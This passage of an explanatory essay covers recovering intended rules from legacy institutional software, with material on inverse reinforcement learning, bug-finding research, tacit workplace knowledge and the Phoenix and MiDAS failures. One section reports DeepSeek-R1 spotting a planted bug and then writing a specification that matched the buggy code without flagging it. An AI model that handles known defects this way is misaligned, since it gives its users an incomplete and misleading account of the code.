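If there were 900 such repayments, the team could show them to the director and explain that families would have paid $15 more on each, or $13,500 in all. A director could judge that much more easily than whether the fee should start "after 30 days" or "at 30 days". Copying first postpones the search for intent, but it also gives the team a reliable way to show what each correction would do and a record of who approved it.

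The approach depends on someone correcting the copied code later. A migration team often has a budget for the move but none for the following year, and once the new system works, there is no longer any pressure to examine its rules. The copied code may also be almost as hard to understand as the original. The Locksmith translator turns each COBOL paragraph into one Java method, so the Java code keeps the old program's structure until someone reorganises it.

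An institution also should not copy certain rules, even temporarily. A faithful copy of Robodebt's software would have kept raising unlawful debts, and a plan to correct the averaging later would not have helped the people who received debts in the meantime. If a team knows or strongly suspects that a rule is unlawful, it should take the rule to someone with authority before the new system goes live. The team can still build the exact copy for testing and switch the rule off before anyone's payments depend on it.

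For most other rules, copying first is safer, as long as the team keeps a list of what it has copied without understanding. District 07 and the thirtieth day would both be on that list. The comparison would show the director which families a change would affect, but not whether the office ever meant to give them the extra day.

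## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a rule from a mistake

Running the old program can show the director that no family in District 07 ever pays a late fee. A mathematical result about people suggests that no number of runs can show whether the office meant to exempt them, unless the team adds assumptions that don't come from the program's behaviour.

### One behaviour, many explanations

AI researchers have long used inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer what people want from what they do. This is difficult because people make mistakes. A man who pays for a gym and never goes may want to be fit but be bad at getting up, or he may have wanted only the feeling of having joined. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether an observer could work out both the wants and the mistakes from behaviour alone.

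They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A *policy* π (unrelated to written policy) gives the person's action in every possible situation. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person values it. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer adds nothing.

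By their first theorem, some planner connects any reward function to any policy. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all, and three absurd explanations fit everybody:

- The person values nothing (R is zero everywhere) and would act this way regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, so R is 1 for the action they take and 0 for any other.
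- The person wants the opposite of what they do and is perfectly bad at getting it.

An observer who then acts for the person can do a lot of damage. Whatever the observer does, some reward function fits everything observed and makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying p to R produces π and takes very little extra code, so no explanation (p, R) can be much simpler than π itself. But a few extra instructions also turn π into each of the absurd explanations, so their complexity exceeds the minimum by at most a small constant, and Occam's razor cannot exclude them.

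Simplicity cannot separate the true explanation from one in which the person wants exactly the opposite either. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) and is about as simple.

These results hold for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proof, that the explanation a sensible person would give is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to include the details of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify the size of that effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, Occam's razor favours the absurd explanations over the sensible one.

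People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some assumptions about what people value and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and show that observation cannot supply them, but they don't conclude that nobody can know what anyone wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) makes some of these assumptions explicit by including false beliefs and known biases in its model of the person. Even then, a few observed actions often fit several explanations.

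### From a person to a program

The result applies by analogy to institutional code. As before, B is the as-built behaviour. Let I be an intended specification, which we assume for simplicity has one right outcome for each case. Let the *error process* e be everything that happened between the intention and the running program, including drafting, coding, patching and forgetting. Then B = e(I).

| The person | The late-fee program |
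|---|---|
| Policy: the action in every situation | As-built behaviour B: the output for every case |
| Reward function: what the person wants | Intended specification I |
| Planner: everything between wants and actions | Error process e: everything between intention and program |
| Perfectly rational, and wants whatever they do | Every line is intended |
| Would act the same whatever they wanted | The programmers would have written this program whatever the office wanted |
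| Wants the opposite of what they do | The office wants a fee exactly where the program charges none |

The first theorem applies to code unchanged, because its proof does not depend on the subject being a person. For any behaviour B and any intended specification I, there is an error process e that turns I into B. The late-fee program's behaviour could therefore be entirely intended, with I = B and no errors, or it could come from an I that charges District 07 and an e that adds the exemption. Running the program on every possible input would not rule out either explanation.

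Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help either. The specification without the exemption is a line shorter, but the error process is then about a line longer, because it has to contain the exemption.

The rest of the analogy is looser. The conjecture about complexity depends on how intricate human bias is, and a program's mistakes may be far simpler. One can be fully described as "the programmer wrote > instead of ≥". The theorem also assumes that the person has a reward function for every situation, while an office may never have formed an intention about some cases. And a director can look at a case and decide it, which provides more information than watching behaviour does.

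Most importantly, the theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. A team replacing an old system usually also has the source code, and perhaps its history and a manual. Most objections to applying the result to software rely on this additional evidence.

### The odds on District 07

Bayes' rule shows how much difference a piece of evidence makes. Suppose the team considers two explanations for the exemption. Either someone with authority waived the fee in District 07 and the waiver still stands, or a programmer switched the fee off for some temporary reason and everyone forgot to switch it back on. For any piece of evidence E:

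odds after E = odds before E × P(E if waiver) / P(E if forgotten patch)

Suppose that, from experience with similar oddities, the team starts with odds of 2 to 3, or a 40% chance, that the exemption is a waiver. It then runs the program on 1,200 late repayments from District 07, and the program charges no fee on any of them. Both explanations predict this with certainty, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 3, however many more such repayments the team tests.

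Now suppose the team searches the old change tickets, the short records programmers kept of each change. The table shows two tickets it might find, each considered separately. The numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if waiver | Probability if forgotten patch | Odds afterwards | Chance of a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 2 : 3 | 40% |
| 1,200 runs without a fee | 1 | 1 | 2 : 3 | 40% |
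| Ticket from March 2009: "No late fees dist 07 during office move. Remove 30 June" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2 : 45 | 4% |
| Ticket from March 2009: "No late fees dist 07 per director's decision" | 0.30 | 0.03 | 20 : 3 | 87% |

The ticket with an end date isn't conclusive, because a director could have made a temporary arrangement permanent without anyone updating the ticket. That possibility is the reason for the 0.02. If the team thought it twice as likely, the chance of a waiver would still be only about 8%. These probabilities depend on how the office kept its records and how often temporary arrangements became permanent there, and running the program would not reveal either.

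When a single run seems conclusive, the team is relying on something it already believed. If the program crashed every 29 February, nobody would want to see a ticket before calling that a mistake, because no office wants its fee program to crash. In Bayes' terms, the prior odds were extreme. Nobody can be as certain about whether a benefits office would waive a 15-dollar fee for one district.

### Names, comments and history

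A team can read the clues that programmers left for one another throughout the source code. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider what reading the code could add, using the example of a poker game between Alice and Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat Alice's, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning hand, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Either motive would lead her to call, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

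Someone who could read the procedure Alice follows could tell which motive she has. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, whereas if she is lovestruck, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if labels in the procedure, such as "card estimate", mean what they seem to mean.

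One label at the benefits office fails this condition, because X9 officially means "address unknown" but clerks use it for bereavement. The labels on the District 07 line are accurate, but they identify the district without explaining why the line exists. If the section of code were named FLOOD-WAIVER, the line would be considerably more likely to be a rule than a mistake, and a comment with a date and a manager's initials might make that more likely still.

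People write clues like these to inform human readers, and the clues don't affect what the program does. If a team renamed every variable consistently and deleted every comment, the outputs would stay the same. So the objection is right that a team can often do better than the theorem suggests, but the team does so by using evidence other than behaviour. A migration can therefore destroy the best evidence of intent while passing every test, which is a good reason to archive the old comments and change history along with the code.

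Testimony can also be out of date, and when it conflicts with the code, someone has to decide which to trust. Chip designers have the same problem. They check a design against assertions, statements about its behaviour that a computer can test. Yu and Zhang (2026) explain in *FormalFixer* that a failed check may mean the design is wrong, the assertion is wrong or the written specification was too vague to formalise. Their repair tool treats the original specification as authoritative and uses the design and assertions only to clarify it or flag conflicts.

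On a benchmark of 38 cases, FormalFixer with GLM-4.7 corrected both the design and the assertions in 89% of cases within five attempts. Without the step that clarifies the specification, it corrected both in 68%. Yu and Zhang chose to treat the specification as correct when the three documents disagree, a rule they could not have derived from the documents themselves. The same rule in the benefits office would make the manual right about the thirtieth day, but the team would need a reason to give the manual that authority.

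### Contradictions inside the code

An analyst can find mistakes without any outside statement of the rules if the code contradicts itself. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) found such mistakes in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD, whose rules were mostly unwritten conventions among hundreds or thousands of programmers.

Their method treats lines of code as evidence of what the programmer believed. Reading data at a memory address implies a belief that the address is valid, while testing whether the address is empty implies a belief that it might be empty. One Linux driver tested for an empty address and, on finding one, tried to print an error message using data stored at that address, which would crash the system. The two beliefs cannot both be right. In one version of Linux, three checks for contradictory or redundant beliefs about addresses found 205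 errors and raised 40 false alarms.

For less certain beliefs, Engler and colleagues used statistics. If programmers nearly always do A before B, the rare place where they don't is a suspect. They ranked suspects with the formula

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is the share expected by default, usually 0.9. A rule that 999 of 1,000 places follow has a z of about 10, so the one deviation goes near the top of the list.

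Suppose the office has 40 programs that charge fees, and 39 treat District 07 like any other district. The z is then about 1.6, which makes the late-fee program mildly suspicious. But a deliberate waiver would produce exactly the same count. Laws and contracts contain many exceptions for small groups, and every exception departs from the usual treatment. A tool that ranked conditions by how unusual they were could have flagged the French exemption for single-child families in the overseas territories as a probable bug in a program that applied it correctly.

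Engler and colleagues state that their statistics rely on the assumption that "Programmers are usually right." This is reasonable for operating systems, where everyone agrees that crashes are bad. Even there, the most common pattern in the code can be a poor guide, because programmers copy each other's code. One mistake they found had been cut and pasted into twenty places, so all twenty instances came from a single error of judgement.

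A contradiction also shows that something is wrong, but not what. Another Linux driver read data at an address and, a few lines later, tested whether the address was empty. Either the test was unnecessary or the earlier read was dangerous, and the code didn't show which. Similarly, the office's manual and program disagree about the thirtieth day, but the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. For District 07 there is no contradiction to find, because no other line of the program implies that its families owe the fee.

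### What people have left in place

The exemption's survival may be evidence that it is intentional. The program has run every night for years, and somebody would surely have removed a mistake by now. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) formalises this argument for household robots. When a robot arrives in a home, people have already arranged the home to suit themselves, so an intact vase in the middle of a busy room is a sign that its owner has been walking around it.

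The algorithm starts from the state s₀ the robot finds on arrival. For each candidate set of preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to s₀ if the owner, Alice, had acted on those preferences. It then weights each total by how plausible θ was beforehand and selects the θ with the highest result. In small simulated rooms, the method inferred that Alice wanted her vase intact. When a basket that had started empty held two apples, it inferred that she wanted apples picked. When a battery was missing and a toy train was still running, it inferred that she was willing to use up batteries to keep the train going.

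The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had occasion to break it, so the intact vase was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked through it. The method did better when it didn't assume where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then passed the vase.

The same reasoning applies to District 07. The exemption's survival is evidence that it was intended only if people had opportunities to remove it. Suppose the office had reviewed the program three times and had someone justify every condition each time. If a genuine waiver had a 95% chance of surviving each review and a forgotten patch had a 50% chance, surviving all three would multiply the odds of a waiver by (0.95/0.5)³, or about 6.9. The chance of a waiver would rise from 40% to about 82%. If nobody had looked at the line since 2009, twenty years of survival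 would be no stronger evidence than one year.

Analysts can easily overestimate how much attention old code has had. Shah and colleagues found that when their algorithm assumed Alice had been active for longer than she had, it treated an unbroken vase as stronger evidence that she cared about it. An analyst who assumes that generations of programmers have scrutinised the District 07 line would make the same error. Establishing whether those reviews took place requires evidence from the office's history, not from the code.

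The method also depends on strong assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice usually chooses the better action when the difference matters. They also give the algorithm a full description of how the room works and a list of features she might care about, which they call unrealistic and hope to relax. The assumption about Alice's choices is a normative one of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it suits one person in a small room better than an office where the people who knew about a line of code have left.

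### What a language model expects

The most serious objection to this argument is that language models are trained on a great deal of code, which gives them strong expectations about what a program is for. A good expectation can make the odds of rule versus mistake extreme before any test, as in the crash example.

In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) describe an April 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. They collected 50 C programs, from textbook exercises to famous algorithms, and planted a small bug in a copy of each. They also made versions with uninformative function names. For each version, the model made three attempts to write a formal specification of what the program required and guaranteed.

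DeepSeek-R1 identified the purpose of nearly every program, even when the program contained a bug and had no helpful name. With the original names, it detected the planted bug in 110 of 150 attempts, but in only 9 of 30 for the famous algorithms. This seems to support the objection, since the model separated purpose from behaviour without documentation.

The model's response to a bug is more relevant to institutional code. One program was supposed to test whether a word reads the same backwards, but it started its comparison one position too far to the right. The model identified the program's purpose and the bug, then wrote a specification that matched the bug, reasoning that its task was to describe the code as given. The researchers saw the same choice in every reasoning trace they examined. When they changed the instructions to say that the code might contain bugs and to ask for the intended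 behaviour, the specifications came closer to it.

The paper's detailed results show that the model identified bugs and targeted the intended behaviour only after someone asked it to, although the introduction states that models almost always did so. A project that uses a model to recover specifications should therefore say whether it wants the code's actual behaviour or the intended behaviour. Better still, it could ask for both and have the model list the differences.

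The model failed to recognise a program's purpose in only three cases. Each program had both a bug and an uninformative name, and the bug made it look like a different but equally sensible program. The late-fee program is similarly ambiguous, because it makes sense as a fee program with or without the line that exempts District 07. Thousands of published examples show how to test whether a word reads the same backwards, but none shows what this office decided about District 07. DeepSeek-R1 is an old model by now, and newer ones presumably notice more bugs, but better general knowledge would not help them recover an unpublished decision.

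### Expectations plus documentation

Models do better when they have a written statement of what the code should do. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They gave two models programmers' comments on 840 Java functions and asked for *postconditions*, statements that must be true whenever a function finishes. The functions came from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs with the faulty and repaired versions of each program.

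In one case, the comment described a setting as the number of characters to display per line. GPT-4 turned this into a check that no line was longer than the setting, and the check failed on the faulty program, which added indentation without counting it towards the line length. Across both models, with and without the code in the prompt, the postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about one in eight. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47, or 9%.

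Daikon infers a program's properties from past runs. It was run on the faulty versions of 101 programs, using tests that passed. In three cases it produced a property that separated the faulty version from the repaired one, and two of those properties were wrong in general. This comparison with another method is somewhat unfair to Daikon, because that method had already caught all 101 bugs. The result still fits the theorem, since Daikon could observe only the faulty program's behaviour.

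The scoring in this study also depended on someone having already decided which version of the code was right. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held in every test of the repaired version and failed on the faulty one. In GPT-4's best setting, only 39% of its individual postconditions compiled and passed all the tests on the repaired version. An office with an unexplained line of code has no repaired version to test against, so it would have to sort the good postconditions from the bad ones itself.

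In later work, a large model revealed more bugs than a small one but still missed most of them. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) trained a small model to write postconditions that can also compare values from before and after a function runs. Its postconditions revealed 80 of 726 Defects4J bugs (11%), while those written in the same format by GPT-5.5, a much larger model, revealed 233 (32%). These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the earlier one in eight because the set of bugs differs.

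Zhang and colleagues also tried the small model on 500 randomly chosen functions that the repairs had not touched. Its postconditions raised 94 alerts. On inspection, 84 were spurious, seven came from ambiguous documentation, and three were clear conflicts between the documentation and the code. GPT-5.5 might raise fewer false alarms, since more of its postconditions were consistent with the repaired code. But an alert from any model shows only that the documentation, the postcondition and the code don't all agree. The researchers don't let the model revise a postcondition just because the code violates it, since that could hide a real conflict from the developer who has to resolve it.

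The small model caught 38% of the bugs whose fix was to add one return statement, but none of the 39 that involved reading or writing streams of data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the rules those bugs broke were typically undocumented. For example, one function added a line break when it had nothing to encode, and no comment stated that empty input should give empty output. A stronger model might infer that rule, because many similar functions follow it. The District 07 exemption is also undocumented, but no general convention covers it.

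### What has to come from outside the code

Each of these methods finds mistakes by adding an assumption to the behaviour. These assumptions suggest what a recovery project must supply beyond the behaviour.

The team needs to rank its sources so that, when the manual and the program disagree, it knows which one to correct or whom to ask. The ranking depends on whose intention counts for a given rule, so it may differ between rules.

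It also needs an estimate of how error-prone this particular program is. Engler and colleagues could assume that programmers are usually right, but an office can check this for its own program. It could pick 50 unexplained conditions at random and trace each as far as records and people's memories allow. If 20 turned out to be deliberate and 30 to be leftovers, the team would have a basis for starting with odds of 2 to 3 that the next unexplained condition is deliberate. The estimate would be rough, because the conditions nobody can trace may differ from the ones the team can trace.

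How strongly an old line of code's survival suggests that it was intended depends on who has reviewed it and when, so the team needs that history too. The team also needs to know which outcomes the institution could not accept, such as a negative fee or an illegal charge. Knowing these lets the team identify some behaviour as a mistake immediately, but this knowledge comes from law, contracts and common sense about how offices work, and it doesn't settle whether a 15-dollar waiver is a rule or a mistake.

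Finally, someone has to confirm what the names and codes mean in use. This is the hardest assumption to check because nothing prompts anyone to do so. The District 07 line looks odd enough to make an analyst curious, but the X9 line matches the manual, and a language model would not flag an office that stops sending letters to an address it doesn't have. Only the clerks know that X9 usually means something else.

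## Tacit exceptions and the work around the software

The clerks' use of X9 is a tacit exception because staff know and apply it, but nobody has written it down as a rule. Other exceptions are easier or harder to find, depending largely on the traces they leave.

### Exceptions by the trace they leave

| Kind of exception | Example | Trace | What the code reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded without a reason | No late fee in District 07 | A condition in the program | The exception, but not its purpose |
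| Carried in data | Clerks enter X9 for bereaved families | Values in a field, an override log or a side spreadsheet | What the program does with the value, but not what staff mean by it |
| Unrecorded | A clerk leaves a new overpayment in her tray while the family's child is in hospital | None, or an ordinary-looking delay | Nothing |
| Not yet met | A flood closes the post office for three weeks and every repayment is late | None | What the program would do, but not what the office would want |

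Strictly speaking, only the clerks' use of X9 and the file in the tray are tacit exceptions. The District 07 exemption may have begun as one, but the program now applies it, and the clerks may not know it exists. The flood has not happened, so nobody has an exception for it yet.

Exceptions carried in data usually arise because the program lacks something that staff need. In the benefits office's program, entering X9 is the only way to stop reminder letters, so clerks enter it for families who shouldn't get them. The data may hint at this. If X9 always meant "address unknown", most of these cases would later show returned mail or a new address. If, say, the office entered X9 on 400 cases last year and the address never changed in 310 of them, an analyst would have good reason to ask the clerks about the code, but could not infer bereavement from the figures alone. Side spreadsheets, like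 the ones Alberta's staff used to value buildings, are also informative, but an inventory of programs will not list them.

A clerk who delays a due date by keeping a file in her tray leaves little evidence of it. If she enters an overpayment nine days late, the program sets a later due date and then applies the rules as usual. The records would look the same if she had been on holiday, so reading more code or records would not show that she meant to delay it. Someone has to ask her or watch her work to find out.

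The set of acceptable outcomes I(x) is still undefined for the flood. An experienced clerk would probably notice the pile of late repayments, ring the director and hold the fees until someone decided. An office that replaces its clerks loses this response as well as their knowledge of past exceptions, and a list of those exceptions would not capture it.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, describe the resulting problem for AI systems, which are given an organisation's procedure but not the staff's knowledge of where it fails. In their example, a policy requires staff to empathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution. It omits the occasion when repeated empathy made things worse because the customer only wanted to know the refund amount. The paper offers a diagnosis and a method, supported mainly by older studies of work. Some of those studies go further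 and suggest that no written account of practice could be complete.

### The case that practice cannot be fully written down

In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied an accounting office whose procedure was to match an order, a delivery record and an invoice before paying a supplier. She describes two employees handling an overdue invoice with incomplete paperwork. They work out from the remaining documents what must have happened, decide what to pay and then complete the file, which ends up looking as though they had followed the procedure from the start.

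It is very hard to recover how staff actually work from their records, because producing orderly records is part of their job. A tidy file shows that they reached an acceptable result, but not how. An AI agent that learned the procedure from a thousand such files would not learn what to do when a document was missing.

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman generalized the argument. A canoeist above a set of rapids may plan to keep left and then pass between two rocks. The plan helps her start in a good position, but once she is in the rapids she responds to the current. Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action and do not determine it in detail. On this view, adding exceptions to the manual gives staff a better resource, but they still have to work out how to apply it to each case.

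Julian Orr spent time with the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The company gave them documentation that led from an error code to a repair. When a machine's behaviour didn't fit its error code, the technicians told each other stories about earlier faults until they found an explanation. These stories also passed on what one technician had learned to the rest.

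John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid used Orr's fieldwork in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (1991) to distinguish canonical practice, the job as manuals and job descriptions present it, from the noncanonical practice that gets the work done. They argued that the technicians' improvisation protected the company from the shortcomings of its instructions but also hid them, because the machines got repaired and managers could believe that the documentation was adequate. The benefits office's director is in a similar position, because the clerks have stopped the reminder letters to bereaved families and so no family complains.

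Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the code and documentation are secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, why it is the way it is, and how to change it sensibly.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. A second team had to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. Although the team had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design and advice from the original programmers, in several important cases it proposed additions that would have undermined the compiler's structure. The original programmers spotted the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing design. Naur concluded that a program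 dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

Naur's claim is too strong when applied to how a program works. People and AI agents now port and repair programs whose authors left long ago, imperfectly but often successfully. The claim is more convincing when applied to how a program relates to the world, such as why District 07 is exempt.

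### What has not been written and what cannot be

Studies like these show that practice went beyond the documents in particular workplaces, but they don't show that nobody could have written the rest down. Xerox later built a database called Eureka, in which technicians recorded repair tips for one another, and much of what had circulated as stories could be written down after all.

The sociologist Harry Collins separates these possibilities in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He calls knowledge *relational* if people could state it but haven't, because of how they deal with one another. They may be keeping it secret, may not realise that the other person needs to be told, or may know too much to list, like a warehouse worker who knows where thousands of items are. *Somatic* knowledge depends on the body, as in balancing on a bicycle, though a machine can do that too. *Collective* knowledge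 belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in it. Collins's example is riding in traffic, where a cyclist has to understand conventions that differ between countries and change over time.

The clerks' use of X9 is relational knowledge. Any of them could explain it in a sentence, but the analysts don't know to ask, and the clerks may assume everybody knows. They may also keep quiet because they are breaking the manual's rule. Li and Zhao warn that lasting, attributable records can discourage people from reporting failures honestly. If the office disciplined a clerk for misusing X9, the others would probably stop mentioning such practices.

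Collective knowledge is closer to what the clerk uses when she judges how patient to be with a family whose child is sick. She could write down "wait while a child is in hospital", but she could not list every circumstance her colleagues would consider equally serious, and their sense of what is serious may change. Current language models have learned much of this kind of knowledge from text, which weakens the argument that only people can apply it. However, they have not learned this office's own conventions unless somebody has recorded them, and they have no authority to decide how lenient the office should be.

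So people can probably write down most exceptions once they have found them. Suchman's argument applies more strongly to cases nobody has anticipated, and some of those will always remain, however long the manual is.

### How often people work around the system

Practitioners often claim that informal rules are common and poorly documented. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) bases this claim on experience building agents and doesn't measure how much is undocumented. There is better evidence from hospitals.

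Many hospitals use barcodes to check that a nurse gives the right medicine to the right patient. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the system raises an alert if something doesn't match. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. The researchers watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, took part in a hospital's analysis of possible failures and examined logs of overridden alerts. Some workarounds arose because a medicine or patient had no barcode, or because a label covered the code. Others arose because the process was awkward, such as when a nurse had to wake a patient to scan a wristband.

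Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines they charted. The true rate of workarounds could be considerably higher, because some nurses scanned a spare copy of a patient's barcode kept away from the bed, which the system logged as a correct scan. However, some of the overrides may have been proper.

A workaround can be common without being an intended rule. The hospital wants nurses to check each patient's identity, and scanning a spare barcode defeats that purpose even if half the ward does it. A workaround that lets a patient sleep may be more defensible. A recovery team that turned every common practice into a rule would preserve the dangerous workarounds along with the sensible ones. Koppel and colleagues recommended changing procedures so that following them is easier than avoiding them.

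In offices, *conformance checking* measures departures from the official process. Software compares each case's logged steps with the prescribed sequence and counts the cases that skip, repeat or reorder a step. It would flag a held case that a benefits clerk released without the required approval. It would miss an X9 entry for a bereaved family, because every step is in order and only the meaning of the code is wrong.

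Timing is easier to measure. Canada's federal payroll system, Phoenix, is meant to receive new employees' details on the day they start work. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) cites an early 2017 analysis showing that departments sent them 8 to 10 days later on average. In 2026, late entry or processing still caused about 70% of overpayments, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). Many departments, like the accounting office that Suchman studied, acted first and completed the record afterwards.

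### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009, the Canadian government began replacing a 40-year-old system that paid about 290,000 employees. It also moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Pay advisers had worked inside each department, where they entered changes, answered questions and corrected errors. The government eliminated about 1,200 of their positions and created 460 for advisers at the new centre. It expected to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year.

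Phoenix went live in two waves in February and April 2016. About 30% of employees had an error in their pay that April, and 51% a year later. By June 2017, the centre's clients had about 494,500 outstanding pay requests, and uncorrected errors across the government exceeded $520 million.

Phoenix had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts. The rules were complicated, but unions and employers had negotiated most of them in writing. Pay advisers also needed tacit knowledge of how to pay someone correctly when the rules interacted and the information was late or incomplete. Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent study based on interviews and workshops with more than 100 people, found that very few people other than the advisers understood how complex this daily work was. Some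 project executives dismissed concerns by describing the project as "replacing a giant calculator".

In October 2014, more than 700 advisers learned that their positions would be eliminated. Many found other jobs before Phoenix started, and many declined to move to Miramichi. The government had no formal way for them to pass on what they knew, even though a newcomer could need several years to master the work.

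The best evidence of the harm this did comes from before Phoenix went live, when faults in the software couldn't have been responsible. Advisers in departments had each handled 184 employees' files on average. The project expected 200 at the new centre and at least 400 once Phoenix was running. In July 2015, with the old software still in use, the centre's advisers could handle only about 150 each. The 460 advisers could manage about 69,000 files, but they had 92,000. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) attributes the shortfall largely to a lack of training and experience.

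That comparison shows that the same software produced worse results with less experienced people. It still doesn't isolate tacit knowledge, because better courses and manuals might have taught the new advisers part of what they lacked, and moving them away from the departments could also have slowed them down.

Much of what followed was ordinary bad design and management. IBM estimated that building and launching Phoenix would cost 274 million dollars, but the approved budget was 155 million. The executives removed or deferred more than 100 functions instead of asking for more money. One of these functions processed retroactive pay, which employees receive when, for example, a temporary promotion is entered in the payroll late. The executives had planned this function and knew it was needed, so its omission did not result from losing retired advisers' unwritten knowledge. The auditors checked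 111 of the functions due at launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed testing and had not been retested.

The executives also cancelled a pilot with one department because of serious defects and a lack of time. A consultant recommended running the old and new systems in parallel. Its report arrived about two weeks before the launch, but the executives went ahead without considering its findings. A parallel run would probably have exposed many of the errors without anyone having to write down what the advisers knew.

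The two kinds of failure made each other worse. A month before the launch, a report listed 69 outstanding defects, 19 of them major. According to Goss Gilroy, the temporary solution for most of them was a workaround by pay advisers. The project was relying on experienced people to compensate for the software while eliminating their jobs on the assumption that the software would replace them.

Keeping the advisers would not have been enough. Another 55 departments and agencies kept about 800 of their own advisers, and the two in this group that the auditors examined also struggled to provide accurate pay information on time. The auditors had no count of outstanding requests for these 55 organisations, so their figures don't measure how much the experienced staff helped.

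Phoenix, the department's new software, included about 200 custom programs that applied some of the pay rules and exchanged data with other systems. The department then decided that it needed to analyse all of them to find the causes of errors, but it started only in March 2017 and had finished six by the end of the audit period that June.

Phoenix is still running in 2026, and people still process most pay changes. In the month to 25 March, the pay centre processed 79,000 transactions manually, about 76% of the total, and 25,000 automatically. The automated share had been slightly higher a year earlier. The centre now assigns teams called "pay pods" to particular organisations, partly so that advisers can learn about the department they serve. This restores some of the knowledge the government lost when it separated advisers from departments.

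A commercial system called Dayforce is to replace Phoenix and more than 30 human-resources systems. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* puts the preliminary cost at more than 4.2 billion dollars, excluding some of the departments' transition costs. The government planned to finish by 2034 but has since shortened the schedule by about three years. Testing with real employee data began in June 2026, and the first three organisations should move fully to Dayforce in 2027, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*. This time, the project is running pay in both Phoenix and Dayforce and comparing the results.

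The government also meant to simplify its rules first, since simpler rules leave less for advisers to interpret. It has standardised about 200 human-resources processes, but it has not agreed simpler pay rules with the unions. Dayforce is therefore building nine extensions for requirements that will not change, including rules on acting and retroactive pay. An AI assistant already handles routine tasks for the advisers, who must review and approve each case.

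### Michigan's MiDAS

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced its mainframe system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. When MiDAS found a discrepancy in a claimant's records, it could flag the case, send a questionnaire, decide whether the claimant had committed fraud, issue a notice and begin collecting money, all without human involvement. Collection included intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one woman first learned that the agency had found her guilty of fraud when the IRS wrote to say that it had seized her refund.

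MiDAS made these decisions with logic trees, which lead from answers to an outcome through fixed branches. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), an appeal decision in a case brought by claimants, explains that failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, as did certain multiple-choice answers. The trial court's earlier *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) says this happened even if the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

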